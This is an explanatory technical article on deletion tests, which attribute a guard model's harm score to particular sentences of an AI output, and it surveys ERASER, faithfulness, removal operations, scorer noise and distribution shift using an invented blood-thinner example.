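# Deletion tests for locating harmful content in AI model outputs

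## What a deletion test measures

A deletion test is a way to find which part of a text accounts for its harm rating. The tester removes one part of an AI model's output, rates the remaining text, and treats the fall in the rating as a measure of how much the removed part mattered. Researchers developed much of the method in the 2010s to explain text classifiers' decisions on material such as film and hotel reviews. People who oversee language models can also use it to find which sentence caused a filter to flag a long answer.

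The *output* is the text that the AI model produced, including its written reasoning if the tester examines that too. A *segment* is any part of the output that the tester removes as one unit, whether a word, a phrase, a sentence or a whole conversation turn. The *scorer* is the classifier or judging model that assigns a text a *harm score*, usually an estimated probability that the text is unsafe. Some scorers are *guard models*, which developers train specifically to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) states that most deployed language models now have one guard model checking the user's request and another checking the reply.

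Guard models differ in what they output. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a guard that labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe, where "controversial" means that the harmfulness depends on context or on whose policy applies. HaloGuard 2.0 produces a probability of harm at every token (a word or piece of a word) of the response. The scorer in *FlexGuard* (2026) gives the assistant's message a numeric risk score. Deletion tests work best with numeric outputs, because these can show changes too small to change a label.

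Write s(x) for the harm score of the full output x. The *deletion effect* of segment i is then

d(i) = s(x) − s(x without i).

A large positive value means the score fell a lot when the segment was deleted. A value near zero means the score barely changed, and a negative value means it rose. An output with n segments needs n + 1 scorings, one for the full text and one for each shortened version.

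### A worked example

In this invented example, a user who takes a blood thinner asks a chatbot about bruises. The chatbot replies in five sentences, and a scorer gives the reply a harm score of 0.92. The tester then removes each sentence in turn.

| Sentence removed | Score of the rest | Deletion effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Blood thinners lower the risk of clots and strokes. | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| 2. Some people bruise easily while taking them. | 0.90 | 0.02 |
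| 3. You can stop your blood thinner today without asking your doctor. | 0.15 | 0.77 |
| 4. Drink water through the day and keep moving. | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| 5. Call an ambulance if your face droops or your speech slurs. | 0.96 | −0.04 |

Sentence 3 accounts for nearly all of the score, and removing any other sentence changes it by at most 0.05. The small negative value for sentence 5 is plausible because a warning may make an answer look slightly safer, so removing it raises the score.

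This example is nearly ideal for a deletion test because only one sentence contains the bad advice, and the remaining four still read like a normal answer. The tester also has to decide whether to cut a segment, mask it, or replace it with neutral text, and the gap itself can distort the score. The example assumes that neither problem arises.

### From erased words to ERASER

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) used the same subtraction in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*. They erased single words from film-review sentences and recorded the relative change in the log-likelihood that a neural network gave to the correct sentiment label. By this measure, "masterpiece" was the most important word for the most accurate of their three networks, followed by "sweetest" and "dreadful". They also ran the test on individual units inside the network.

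Li and colleagues also found negative values. The phrase "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" is strong praise, and the network predicted praise more confidently once "bonehead" was deleted. Because they measured against the correct label, a negative value identified a word that had pushed the network towards a mistake. A harm score does not include a correct answer to compare against, so the −0.04 for the ambulance sentence shows that deleting it raised the score, but not whether the higher score is more accurate.

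Li and colleagues also looked for the smallest set of words whose removal would change a network's decision on hotel reviews averaging 120 words. Checking every subset of the words in a 120-word review would take about 10^36 trials, so they trained a second network by reinforcement learning to choose the words, with a reward that shrank as it removed more of them. The search is trivial for the blood-thinner answer. If the scorer flags anything above 0.5, the smallest set is sentence 3 alone.

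DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned tests of this kind into standard measures. ERASER is a benchmark of seven text datasets, including film reviews, fact-checking claims and reports of clinical trials, in which human annotators marked the passages that support each answer. It scores a chosen set of passages in two ways, both based on the probability that the model gives to its own predicted label:

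- *Comprehensiveness* is the fall in that probability when the tester removes all the chosen passages together. A high value suggests that the choice left out little of what the model used.
- *Sufficiency* is the fall when the tester keeps the chosen passages and removes everything else. Here a low value is good, because it means that the passages alone preserve most of the score.

The sufficiency measure is easy to read backwards, because a lower value means the chosen passage keeps more of the original score on its own. Suppose the tester chooses sentence 3 of the medical answer, and that sentence alone scores 0.88. Comprehensiveness is 0.92 − 0.15 = 0.77, and sufficiency is 0.92 − 0.88 = 0.04, so the sentence keeps about 96% of the original score. Sufficiency falls below zero when the chosen passage alone scores higher than the whole text, which could easily happen with a dangerous sentence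 surrounded by warnings.

Both measures require someone to decide how much text to select. To avoid relying on one cut-off, DeYoung and colleagues also ranked the words of each text by supposed importance, removed the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent, and averaged the falls in score. This average is called AOPC, for "area over the perturbation curve". It is higher when the ranking puts the influential text first. If the tester removes sentences 3, 2 and 1 in that order and the score drops to 0.15, 0.13 and 0.12, the falls average 0.79. Removing them in the order 1, 2, 3 might give scores of 0.91, 0.89 and 0.12, for an average fall of only 0.28, although both runs leave the same two sentences.

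Removing any text can lower a score, so these numbers mean little without a comparison. DeYoung and colleagues therefore also tested random rankings. On film reviews, the score fell by an average of 0.058 with a random ranking and 0.187 with rankings from LIME, a method that repeatedly perturbs a text and fits a simple model to the results. The difference of 0.129 is a better measure of LIME's rankings than 0.187 alone.

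Later work uses the same names for the measures but sometimes calculates them differently. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) divides each fall by the original score. This raises the blood-thinner sentence's comprehensiveness only from 0.77 to 0.84, but an output that goes from 0.30 to 0.05 would get 0.83, although its score falls by only 0.25. In *When Explainability Meets Privacy*, Dhaini, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2025) measure the probability of the true label, while ERASER measures that of the predicted label. A test for harm measures the probability of "unsafe", whichever verdict the scorer reached. Comprehensiveness figures from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

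### Three questions about a flagged output

A deletion test gives direct evidence only about what affected the score a flagged output received. People who examine the output usually also want to know where the harmful content is and what led the model to write it.

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation identifies what the scorer used. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) contrast it with *plausibility*, which is how convincing the explanation is to humans. They give the example of a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that sounds right but has nothing to do with how the model reached its prediction. That may be worse than giving the judge no explanation. They argue that human opinion should play no part in testing faithfulness, because people cannot tell by looking what a model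 relied on.

Erasing text is one way to test an explanation's faithfulness without asking people. If an explanation points to sentence 3, removing sentence 3 ought to change the score. Jacovi and Goldberg treat this as a stress test and point out that it assumes the parts of a text contribute independently. They also doubt that any explanation will be perfectly faithful, and would rather grade faithfulness than declare it present or absent. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because researchers can only measure it through proxies, and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

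Even if the deletion test is entirely faithful and sentence 3 really did move the scorer, that does not establish where the harm is. Suppose the sentence instead read "Do not stop your blood thinner today without asking your doctor", which is good advice. A crude scorer that reacts to "stop your blood thinner" might still give the answer 0.92, and removing the sentence might still lower the score to 0.15. The deletion effect would be 0.77, the same as before, even though the new sentence is harmless.

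Real guard models make this kind of error. Lenin and colleagues found that their guard flagged "crack" when it meant a pastry, "coke" when it meant a drink, and the phrase "kill the lights". A deletion test on one of those responses would probably identify the innocent word. That is the right result for a developer who wants to repair the guard, but a reviewer would be mistaken to treat the word as harmful content.

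A deletion test can also fail if the guard that scores the response relies on the prompt instead. Lenin and colleagues define the *onset* of harm as the first character of the earliest span that makes a response unsafe. In their first training set, about 98% of the unsafe responses were harmful from the first token, so a guard could do well in training by classifying the prompt alone. They checked for this with matched pairs, in which the same prompt has both a safe and an unsafe response, and the guard classified 13.9% of the pairs correctly. Removing any segment of the response would probably have little effect on such a guard's score, even if that segment contained the harm. Lenin and colleagues retrained the guard on pairs designed to reduce its reliance on the prompt. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) addresses the same problem with a guard that compares how well the words of the response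 fit the labels "unsafe" and "safe", given the prompt.

Harmful text can also have little or no deletion effect. Suppose sentence 4 recommended daily ibuprofen, which raises the risk of bleeding in people on blood thinners. If the scorer's training never covered that interaction, the sentence's deletion effect would stay near zero. The output's starting score also limits the effect. A probability cannot fall below zero, so an output that starts at 0.10 cannot contain a segment with a deletion effect above 0.10, however dangerous the text is. Scorers miss harmful outputs often enough for this to matter. On WildGuardTest, one of six English test sets, even the retrained HaloGuard failed to flag 30.1% of the harmful responses.

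ERASER offers some evidence that the words that most affect a model's output can differ from the words people would mark. On film reviews, rankings based on attention (the weights that a network gives to different words) agreed with the human markings better than LIME's rankings did, at 0.417 against 0.280 on a measure where higher means closer agreement. But deleting the words that LIME ranked highest caused a larger average fall in the classifier's score, at 0.187 against 0.129 for attention.

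A deletion test also cannot show what led the model to write the harmful sentence. Sentence 2 of the medical answer, the harmless remark about bruising, has a deletion effect of 0.02, but it might still have led the model to tell the user to stop the medicine. The user's question or something in the model's training data might also have done so. Removing sentence 2 from the finished answer leaves sentence 3 in place, so it doesn't show whether the model would have written sentence 3 without it. To find out, the tester would have to remove sentence 2 and let the model write the rest again, which is a regeneration test.

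A flagged output normally involves two models, one that wrote the text and one that scored it. The deletion effect describes the scoring model's behavior, not the writing model's. This distinction didn't arise in the classifier studies by Li and colleagues and DeYoung and colleagues, where a single network classified human-written text.

Subramanian, Islam and Khan (2026), in *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, ran both kinds of test on conversations in which a user gradually talks a chatbot into something unsafe. In one, they removed the user text that their method ranked highest, up to 15% of the user's words, and gave the remaining conversation to the guard model Llama Guard. On one set of conversations, 50.6% of its "unsafe" decisions became "safe", against 17.7% when the removed words were random. This concerns what moved Llama Guard. In the other test they removed user text and then had the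 chatbot write its later replies afresh, and 84.3% of the eligible unsafe final replies came out safe. This concerns what led the chatbot to produce them. (The two percentages come from different conversations and are not a contest.)

Subramanian and colleagues' dataset also shows how easily the two can be confused. To label evidence, they replaced a piece of user text with something neutral, replayed the conversation, and recorded how much the unsafe score fell, counting a drop of 0.40 or more as strong evidence. This is the same subtraction as d(i), but the second score is for a newly written reply, so the drop measures how the user text influenced the model that wrote the reply.

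### Where the evidence comes from

Much of the direct evidence on deletion tests comes from text other than AI models' answers. Subramanian and colleagues take evidence only from the user's turns and use the assistant's turns as context. Two recent tests on guard models used prompts. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, built a guard that lists the phrases in a prompt behind each "unsafe" verdict, and they report that its verdicts depend on those phrases. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026), masking the one, two or three words that the guard rated most unsafe made its classification of prompts steadily worse. That result covers a whole test set and does not show how far the score of any single prompt fell. Work on ordinary text classification is older and continues. Dhaini and colleagues used film reviews,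 news articles and customer reviews, and *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* used short requests of the kind people send to a bank or a voice assistant.

Deletion tests may give different results on outputs than on prompts. As Lenin and colleagues note, a request for arson techniques is harmful in itself, but the reply may be a refusal or an explanation of how investigators examine fires. Harmful and harmless replies share much of their vocabulary and differ in whether they give usable detail. A reply can also begin by declining and then give the procedure. In the data that Lenin and colleagues built to correct their guard, about half of the unsafe responses begin with safe text. A few alarming words may decide the verdict on a prompt, but tests on prompts cannot establish whether so few would decide the verdict on a five-paragraph reply. A percentage from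 such a test should therefore be labeled as a result for prompts.

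## How segments are chosen, removed and re-scored

An output's segments are ranked by deletion effect. Splitting, removing and re-scoring each involve choices that can change the ranking.

### Choosing the segments

Language models process tokens, and a tokenizer may split a blood-pressure reading such as 68/40 into several of them. Most people would rather see a ranking of words. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, tested models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers without writing any text, and grouped tokens into words throughout. On the one model tested both ways, grouping tokens into words changed the average fall in score by at most 0.03.

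Deleting a single word can reverse the meaning of a phrase. For example, the harmless sentence "Do not stop your blood thinner today without asking your doctor" becomes dangerous advice if the tester deletes "not". The score would probably rise, but only because the tester had created a harmful sentence that the model never wrote.

Removing a word may also change the score very little if its neighbors carry the same message. In one of Delaunay's examples, a model gave a probability of 0.987 that a patient with "sudden facial droop and slurred speech" needed immediate care. Removing any single word lowered this by less than 0.01. "Minutes" ranked first, and "glasses" and "arrived" ranked above "slurred".

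Removing whole sentences avoids much of this, since the remaining text is usually still grammatical. AI outputs also contain lists and tables, which need their own rules. *Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter and colleagues, 2026) used fixed rules that treat a sentence, a table row or a heading as one unit. Its test documents had about 37 units on average. Sentences still depend on each other. If sentence 4 of the medical answer were "Do the same with your other pills", removing sentence 3 would change what "the same" meant.

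Longer blocks keep such instructions together, but they make it harder to tell which sentences are harmful. Removing sentences 2 to 4 of the medical answer as one block would have a large effect, and part of it would be wrongly attributed to the harmless remark about bruising. One compromise is to start with blocks and then split the most influential one. For 40 sentences in eight equal paragraphs, this takes nine scorings to rank the paragraphs and five more to rank the sentences in the top one. This method can miss harm that the model spread over several paragraphs.

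### Taking a segment out

The simplest removal operation is to cut the segment and close the gap. The alternatives put something in its place. Here are four ways to remove "without asking your doctor" from sentence 3, with an invented example of what a model might write as infill:

| Removal operation | Text that the scorer receives | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Cut | You can stop your blood thinner today. | A fluent sentence that is still bad advice |
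| Mask tokens | You can stop your blood thinner today ■ ■ ■ ■. | The length of the phrase, and a sign that something is missing |
| Neutral replacement | You can stop your blood thinner today, as mentioned here. | Filler with a slight meaning of its own |
| Model-written infill | You can stop your blood thinner today if your doctor agrees. | A natural sentence with new content |

The infill would probably lower the score most, but mainly because the model added a safeguard. On another run, the model might write "without any risk" and raise the score. A tester who uses infill should therefore try several versions and average the results. This takes extra model calls and, as Delaunay notes, makes the test less repeatable.

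Cutting a word brings its neighbors together, which can change how a model relates them. *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* (2022) instead replaces each word with the token for an unknown word, so that the other words keep their positions. It avoids mask tokens because some models are trained to predict the word behind a mask, so they might partly restore what the tester removed. Many guard models are built from chat models. Delaunay, who cut words by default, points out that chat models' original training included no mask tokens, so a mask is unfamiliar to them unless developers later train them on masked text.

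Model-written infill produces the most natural sentences, but more natural text does not guarantee a better ranking. *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2021) used cutting and the unknown-word token only as baselines for comparison with infill. In *Double Trouble* (2021), however, replacing single words with infill gave worse rankings than cutting them.

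Few replacements are entirely neutral. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) gives an example with images. If the important pixels form an oval, placing them on a plain gray background might lead a classifier to label the image a balloon. In text, a note such as "this part was removed" might itself make a guard model more likely to classify the passage as unsafe. For whole sentences, cutting is a sensible default. The tester can then repeat the test on the top few segments with a second operation, which requires only a few more scorings.

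### Re-scoring the rest

Only the segment should change between scorings. A guard model that rates a reply normally receives the user's prompt too, so the tester edits only the reply. The wording of the request to the scorer should also stay the same. Delaunay found that asking two questions in one request, instead of separately, changed 15.2% of one model's answers to multiple-choice questions.

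Software updates can also change the number a scorer returns. The formula for a field called "confidence" changed between two releases of the program that ran Delaunay's models. For one set of probabilities, the old formula gives 0.632 and the new one gives 0.844. If the tester scored the full output before such an update and the shortened versions after it, every deletion effect would be wrong.

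Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeLLM*, apply the same subtraction to single tokens. Their harm score is a weighted average of an outside classifier's score and the probability that the language model itself assigns to "harmful" when prompted to judge the text. A token's effect is therefore a weighted average of the changes in these two scores, and opposite changes can cancel out. If the weights are equal and removing a token lowers the classifier's score by 0.40 but raises the model's own score by 0.30, the combined effect is only 0.05, so recording the two parts separately is useful.

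SafeLLM then edits the model so that it no longer produces the harmful content. However, its published algorithm chooses which token to suppress by how strongly the model's internal layers promoted it, not by the effect of deleting it. Jailbreak prompts (prompts meant to bypass safety training) succeeded 84.1% of the time on one model before the edit and 4.2% after it. This is evidence that the editing works, but it does not test whether token removal finds the right token.

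### Probabilities, log-odds and labels

Suppose that removing a sentence lowers the harm score from 0.999 to 0.98. As a probability, that is a fall of only 0.019. The *log-odds* of a probability p are

ln(p / (1 − p)),

and on this scale the score falls from about 6.9 to 3.9. The odds of "unsafe" have gone from 999 to 1 down to 49 to 1. A fall from 0.60 to 0.40 looks ten times as large in probability, but in log-odds it is only 0.8.

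Log-odds are often closer than probabilities to the scorer's raw output. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) explains that most guard models do not output probabilities directly. The tester calculates them from the logits, the raw scores that the model gives to label words such as "safe" and "unsafe". With two labels, the log-odds are the logit for "unsafe" minus the logit for "safe". When the probability is near 0 or 1, a large change in the log-odds may barely change it.

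Log-odds also make effects easier to add up, which is why *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) fits its linear models to them. Hama and colleagues show that inputs to a logistic regression, which each add a fixed amount to the log-odds, appear to interact when the output is measured as a probability.

Switching between probability and log-odds cannot change the order of single deletions from one output. Every deletion effect is measured from the same full score, so the segment whose removal leaves the lowest score ranks first on either scale. The switch does change the relative size of the effects. In the medical answer, removing the dangerous sentence lowers the log-odds by 4.2, and removing the ambulance warning raises them by 0.7. The warning's effect is 18% as large as the dangerous sentence's in log-odds, but only 5% in probability. The choice of scale matters more when the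 tester averages effects over many outputs or compares one output with another.

Log-odds can also exaggerate differences between very low scores. A fall from 0.001 to 0.0001 is a change of 2.3 in log-odds. Delaunay found no consistent benefit from log-odds on ordinary text. A large change in log-odds also doesn't mean that the scorer's probabilities are right. *Safety Reconstructed* reports that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the strongest classifiers it tested, but their confidence estimates were less reliable. It is best to publish the scores before and after each deletion so that readers can calculate the change in either probability or log-odds.

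A safe/unsafe label loses most of the information in a score. With a threshold of 0.5, a fall from 0.99 to 0.51 leaves the label unchanged, while a fall from 0.501 to 0.499 flips it. A tester who sees only labels cannot tell the first case from a deletion that had no effect, or the second from one that had a very large effect.

### Averaging out a noisy judge

Some scorers return the same number every time, as Delaunay's models did, but a general-purpose language model that rates text from 1 to 10 often gives the same text different scores. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models score the same answers 50 times each. The scores for a given answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, and this noise made up 44.7% of the variation in scores. That share is probably high because the answers were all good and so differed little in quality. When the judges chose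 between pairs of answers in another test, setting the temperature (the randomness of the model's word choice) to zero made their choices more consistent but did not remove the noise.

These judges rated general quality, and a judge of harm might be more consistent. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) scored the same outputs for safety awareness three times and found very little variation. But it reports variation per tested model, and averaging over many outputs could hide noise in individual scores. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), even the most consistent judges departed from their most common rating about a quarter of the time. A tester can check a particular judge by having it score the full output ten times before deleting anything.

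A deletion effect is the difference between two noisy scores, so it is noisier than either. If one score has standard deviation σ and the tester scores each version k times, the averaged effect has a standard deviation of

σ × √(2/k).

With Yagubyan's 0.6 points, the standard deviation of the difference between two versions' scores is 0.85 points if each is scored once and 0.27 if each is scored ten times. Ranking makes the problem worse. If none of 40 sentences had a real effect, the highest-ranked one would still typically be about 1.3 points above the average by luck, assuming normally distributed noise. Ten scorings per version would reduce this to about 0.4. To save calls, the tester can score every version a few times and then collect new scores for the leading candidates, since the first scores helped to put those candidates at the top.

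*When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) measured how much averaging repeated runs steadied the results of a whole safety audit. For models with their safety training intact, a single run typically differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points out of 100, and the average of nine runs differed by 0.9 points. Each run included new conversations, so the judge did not cause all of the variation. The nine runs were also among the ten in the reference average, so the 0.9-point figure makes averaging look more effective than it is.

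Repeated scoring cannot correct for the wording of the judge's instructions. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested twelve versions of the instructions with a single judge, which rated between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's responses harmful, depending on the version. The tester should use one version throughout, and might repeat the ranking with another to see whether the same segments rank highest.

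### What the scorings cost

For an output of 40 sentences, the number of scorer calls grows quickly with the number of combinations:

| Test | Scorer calls |
|---|---|
| Each sentence alone | 41, including the full output |
| Every pair as well | 780 more, or 821 in total |
| Every possible subset | 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion |

Delaunay's fastest model took 23 milliseconds per call on short texts. At that speed, single deletions would take about one second, all pairs about 19 seconds, and all subsets about 800 years. The slowest model took about 830 milliseconds, so all pairs would take over 11 minutes. Repeating each scoring ten times would multiply these totals by ten.

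Cheng and colleagues save time by training a small linear model to predict deletion effects from the scorer's attention weights. Their method needs only the original scoring and adds 2–7% to the time, whereas deleting segments one at a time took 33 to 36 times as long as this method. Because these effects are predicted, the tester should still delete the few segments with the largest predicted effects to check them.

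### The order of removal

In single deletions, the tester puts each segment back before removing the next. In *cumulative* removal, as in the AOPC measure, removed segments stay out, and the tester usually starts with the one that had the largest effect on its own. In *greedy* removal, the tester tries removing every remaining segment at each step, then removes the one that lowers the score most.

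An example adapted from Hama and colleagues shows how the two can differ. Removing sentences 1, 2 and 3 separately lowers the log-odds by 3, 2 and 1. But sentences 1 and 2 overlap, so removing both lowers the log-odds by 3.5 instead of 5. If the full output starts at 3.0, the results are:

| Order of removal | After one | After two | After three | Average fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative: 1, 2, 3 | 0.0 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 3.67 |
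| Greedy: 1, 3, 2 | 0.0 | −1.0 | −1.5 | 3.83 |

Once sentence 1 is gone, removing sentence 2 lowers the log-odds by only 0.5, so the greedy method removes sentence 3 next. Shapley values, which average a segment's contribution over every possible order, would still rank sentence 2 above sentence 3, at 1.25 against 1. A graph of the score after each removal is called a *deletion curve*, and the area under it shrinks as the average fall in the score grows.

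Greedy removal of all 40 sentences takes 821 scorings, as many as testing every sentence and every pair of sentences. Stopping after ten removals reduces this to 356. Cumulative removal takes only 50 scorings for ten removals, including the 41 used to rank the sentences. Because the greedy method compares only single removals at each step, it can also miss two sentences that matter only when the tester removes both.

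Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *From Scoring to Explanations*, used cumulative removal on long texts. They gave models 1,230 transcripts, each covering 15 minutes of a mathematics lesson, and had them rate the quality of the teachers' feedback from 1 to 7. They ranked the sentences either by Shapley values or by asking a language model to list the most influential ones. They then removed the top ten in order, re-scoring the text after each removal. Each removal changed the score by an average of 0.003 to 0.039 points, depending on the model.

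The ten changes add up to the total fall, so even the largest average means a fall of only about 0.4 points after ten deletions. For the same reason, the average would be the same if Bueno and colleagues had removed the same ten sentences in a different order. Only the curve shows whether the most influential sentence came first. Some of their curves rose and fell as they removed more sentences.

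These effects are small, but the rankings did find sentences that mattered to the score. For Qwen3 235B, the model with the largest average effect, removing ranked sentences changed the score by 0.039 points per removal, compared with −0.004 for random sentences of similar length. The small effects may be due as much to the scorers as to the transcripts. The most accurate scorer was wrong by 0.96 points on average, no better than giving every transcript the same score, and its ratings had a standard deviation of only 0.16. A scorer that gives almost every text the same rating will produce a nearly flat deletion curve regardless of where the important sentences are. Testers should check that the scorer can distinguish harmful outputs from harmless ones before they take a flat curve as a sign that harm is spread through an output.

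## When the score changes because the text is damaged

Deleting a segment removes its content but also leaves a gap in the text. Most scorers were trained on complete texts, so a text with a gap may be unlike anything in their training data. This mismatch, called *distribution shift*, may change the score regardless of the segment's content.

### False alarms and false reassurance

The damage can push the score either way. Here are two invented cases, in which positive numbers mean that the harm score fell:

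| Segment removed | Effect of losing the content | Effect of the damage | Deletion effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, and the scorer rates broken text as safer | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Harmful, and the scorer rates broken text as more suspicious | 0.30 | −0.25 | 0.05 |

The first case is a false alarm, in which a harmless sentence appears to matter, and the second is false reassurance, in which a harmful sentence appears not to. The tester can measure only the last column.

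Some removals damage the text more than others, which can make the ranking of the segments wrong. An answer without its closing pleasantry still looks normal, but a numbered list without its first item starts at 2. If every removal did the same damage, the ranking would still be right.

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue that the cause of a lower score is unambiguous for a single trained scorer, because the tester replaced some words and this scorer rates the new text lower. They disagree with the usual claim that nobody can tell whether the lost content or the damage caused the fall. A different scorer, trained on texts with gaps, might have reacted differently, but that doesn't make this scorer's result ambiguous.

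Their own objection is that the score on unfamiliar text also depends on things nobody meant to measure, such as the random numbers that set the network's starting weights, when people expect the result to reflect what the scorer learned from its data. They give the example of a network trained to classify single words as positive or negative. The mask symbol never appeared in that training, so the network's score for it is arbitrary, and a tester who masks words one at a time compares every word's score with that same arbitrary number.

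On this view, when a deletion changes the score by damaging the text, a reviewer learns how the scorer responds to damaged text but little about why it flagged the original.

Hase and colleagues also showed that the way tokens are removed affects a model's accuracy by itself. They trained ten copies each of two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on film reviews and on pairs of sentences. They removed 20, 50 or 80% of the tokens at random, using five removal operations. Each operation removed the same tokens, so differences in accuracy had to come from how they were removed. On film reviews, setting the removed tokens' internal values to zero lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than masking them did.

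Averaging over model-written infill was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best operation, even though *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) found that model-written replacements consistently look like normal text to the model under test. This is probably because fluent infill can still add misleading content.

### How guard models react to altered text

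Guard models sometimes change their scores even when nothing has been deleted. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, had a language model rephrase responses and compared how six guard models rated the versions. In their opening example, a guard gives "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a 0.98 probability of being safe, but gives "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41. Both sentences are refusals, but their harm scores would be 0.02 and 0.59.

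For four of the six guards, verdicts changed most often on borderline responses, but they also changed often on responses with high harm scores, which is where deletion tests usually start. Among responses with a harm score of at least 0.75, between 36% and 75%, depending on the guard, had at least one paraphrase that the same guard rated safe, so the score fell by at least 0.25 with no harmful content removed. Among responses that the guards confidently rated safe, fewer than 1% had a paraphrase that changed the verdict. The 36% to 75% range is uncertain because round values such as 50% and 75% suggest that few responses scored that high. A small language model both wrote the paraphrases and checked their meaning, so some of them may have softened the original.

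Incomplete text can also cause false alarms. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, trained harm detectors on complete responses and then ran them on responses as they grew token by token. The largest detector wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless responses when it checked them complete, and 36.8% when it checked them as they grew. Some of this increase comes from checking each response many times, which creates more chances for a mistake.

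In the extreme case, the whole response is missing. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the guard model Llama Guard on prompts with full responses, then gave it the prompts alone. At its usual threshold, it flagged almost every case, although only 3.6% of the responses in the test set were harmful. If a tester deleted a response segment by segment, such a guard's score might fall when the harmful part was removed, then rise again as less of the response remained.

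The same experiments suggest that guards can tolerate moderate loss of text. Given only the first 30% of each response, the five classifiers that Mishra and colleagues tested kept about 85–95% of their full-response AUPRC, which measures how well a classifier ranks harmful responses above harmless ones. But a classifier's scores can all drift upwards without changing that ranking, and this is enough to distort a deletion effect. The opening of a response is also still ordinary text, while a response with its middle removed may not be.

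### What repeated masking did to older classifiers

Researchers have used removal tests to compare classifiers as well as explanations. If masking a few important words changed one classifier's predictions faster than another's, they considered the first more interpretable. *Robust Infidelity* (Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz, 2023) tested that assumption on BERT and RoBERTa classifiers for film reviews, climate tweets and two sets of online comments labeled for toxicity.

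For each text, they ranked the tokens by integrated gradients, a method that estimates each token's contribution from the network's internal sensitivities. They masked the top-ranked token, then the next, and stopped when the verdict changed. *Fidelity* was 1 minus the average share of tokens masked by that point, expressed here as a percentage. A high value means that masking a few tokens was usually enough. On Wikipedia comments, the two classifiers were almost equally accurate but behaved very differently:

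| Measure | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Macro F1 (accuracy balanced across classes) | 90.3 | 90.7 |
| Fidelity | 30.4 | 11.8 |
| Texts whose verdict never changed | 9% | 86% |

About 91% of the comments in the dataset were inoffensive, and masking words in an inoffensive comment should not make it toxic. RoBERTa's stable classifications were therefore mostly a good sign, although it looks worse by this measure. BERT's classification changed on 91% of the texts. If the sample had the same mix as the dataset, masking alone changed most of those from inoffensive to toxic.

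One of their film-review examples shows the opposite error. A classifier rated "The beautiful images and solemn words" 99.1% positive. After Crothers and colleagues masked "beautiful", "images" and "solemn", the rating had fallen to 71.7%, but masking two more words raised it to 94.8%. When they deleted words instead of masking them, the rating never fell below 88%, and "words" alone scored 94.6%. A tester who looked only at the final scores might conclude that the praise hardly mattered.

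They then checked whether masked texts lie outside the training distribution by comparing the networks' internal representations of texts before and after masking. The average representation moved further from the original as they masked more tokens. Film reviews averaged 12 tokens, and masking two was enough to move them far outside the region normal reviews occupied. Wikipedia comments averaged 97 tokens and moved less per masked token, but changing a verdict usually required much more masking, about 70% of the text for BERT and 88% for RoBERTa.

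This is good evidence that the networks represent masked texts as unusual, but weaker evidence that the unusualness caused the verdicts to change. Crothers and colleagues infer that cause from the two patterns occurring together. They conclude that these scores can be used to compare explanations of the same classifier, but should not be used to compare different classifiers. Removing one sentence out of 40 is also far milder than masking most of a comment.

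The debate continues with newer models. In a position paper, *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that removal tests are unreliable for large language models. Removing a comma can change a model's answer, and a model may still predict the same sentiment after every word that expressed it has been removed.

### Comparing with random removals

If any removal can move the score, the tester needs to know whether removing a particular segment moves it more than other removals of the same size. A *random control* makes that comparison:

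1. Choose a segment by some means other than its deletion effect, such as a reviewer's judgment or a separate explanation method.
2. Remove it and record the deletion effect.
3. Pick m other pieces of the output at random, each as large as the chosen segment, and remove each one separately with the same operation.
4. Count b, the number of random pieces with a deletion effect at least as large as the chosen segment's.
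5. Calculate the p-value, p = (b + 1) / (m + 1).

The p-value is the probability of ranking at least this high if the chosen segment were no different from a random pick. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, explain why both parts of the fraction need the extra 1. An unremarkable segment is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that b or fewer controls match or beat it is (b + 1) / (m + 1). Many published analyses used b/m instead, which gives an impossible p-value of zero when no control does as well. With 20 controls and a 5% limit, using b/m wrongly flags 9.5% of unremarkable segments. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the conditions under which the formula is exact, including that the random draws must differ from one another and from the original.

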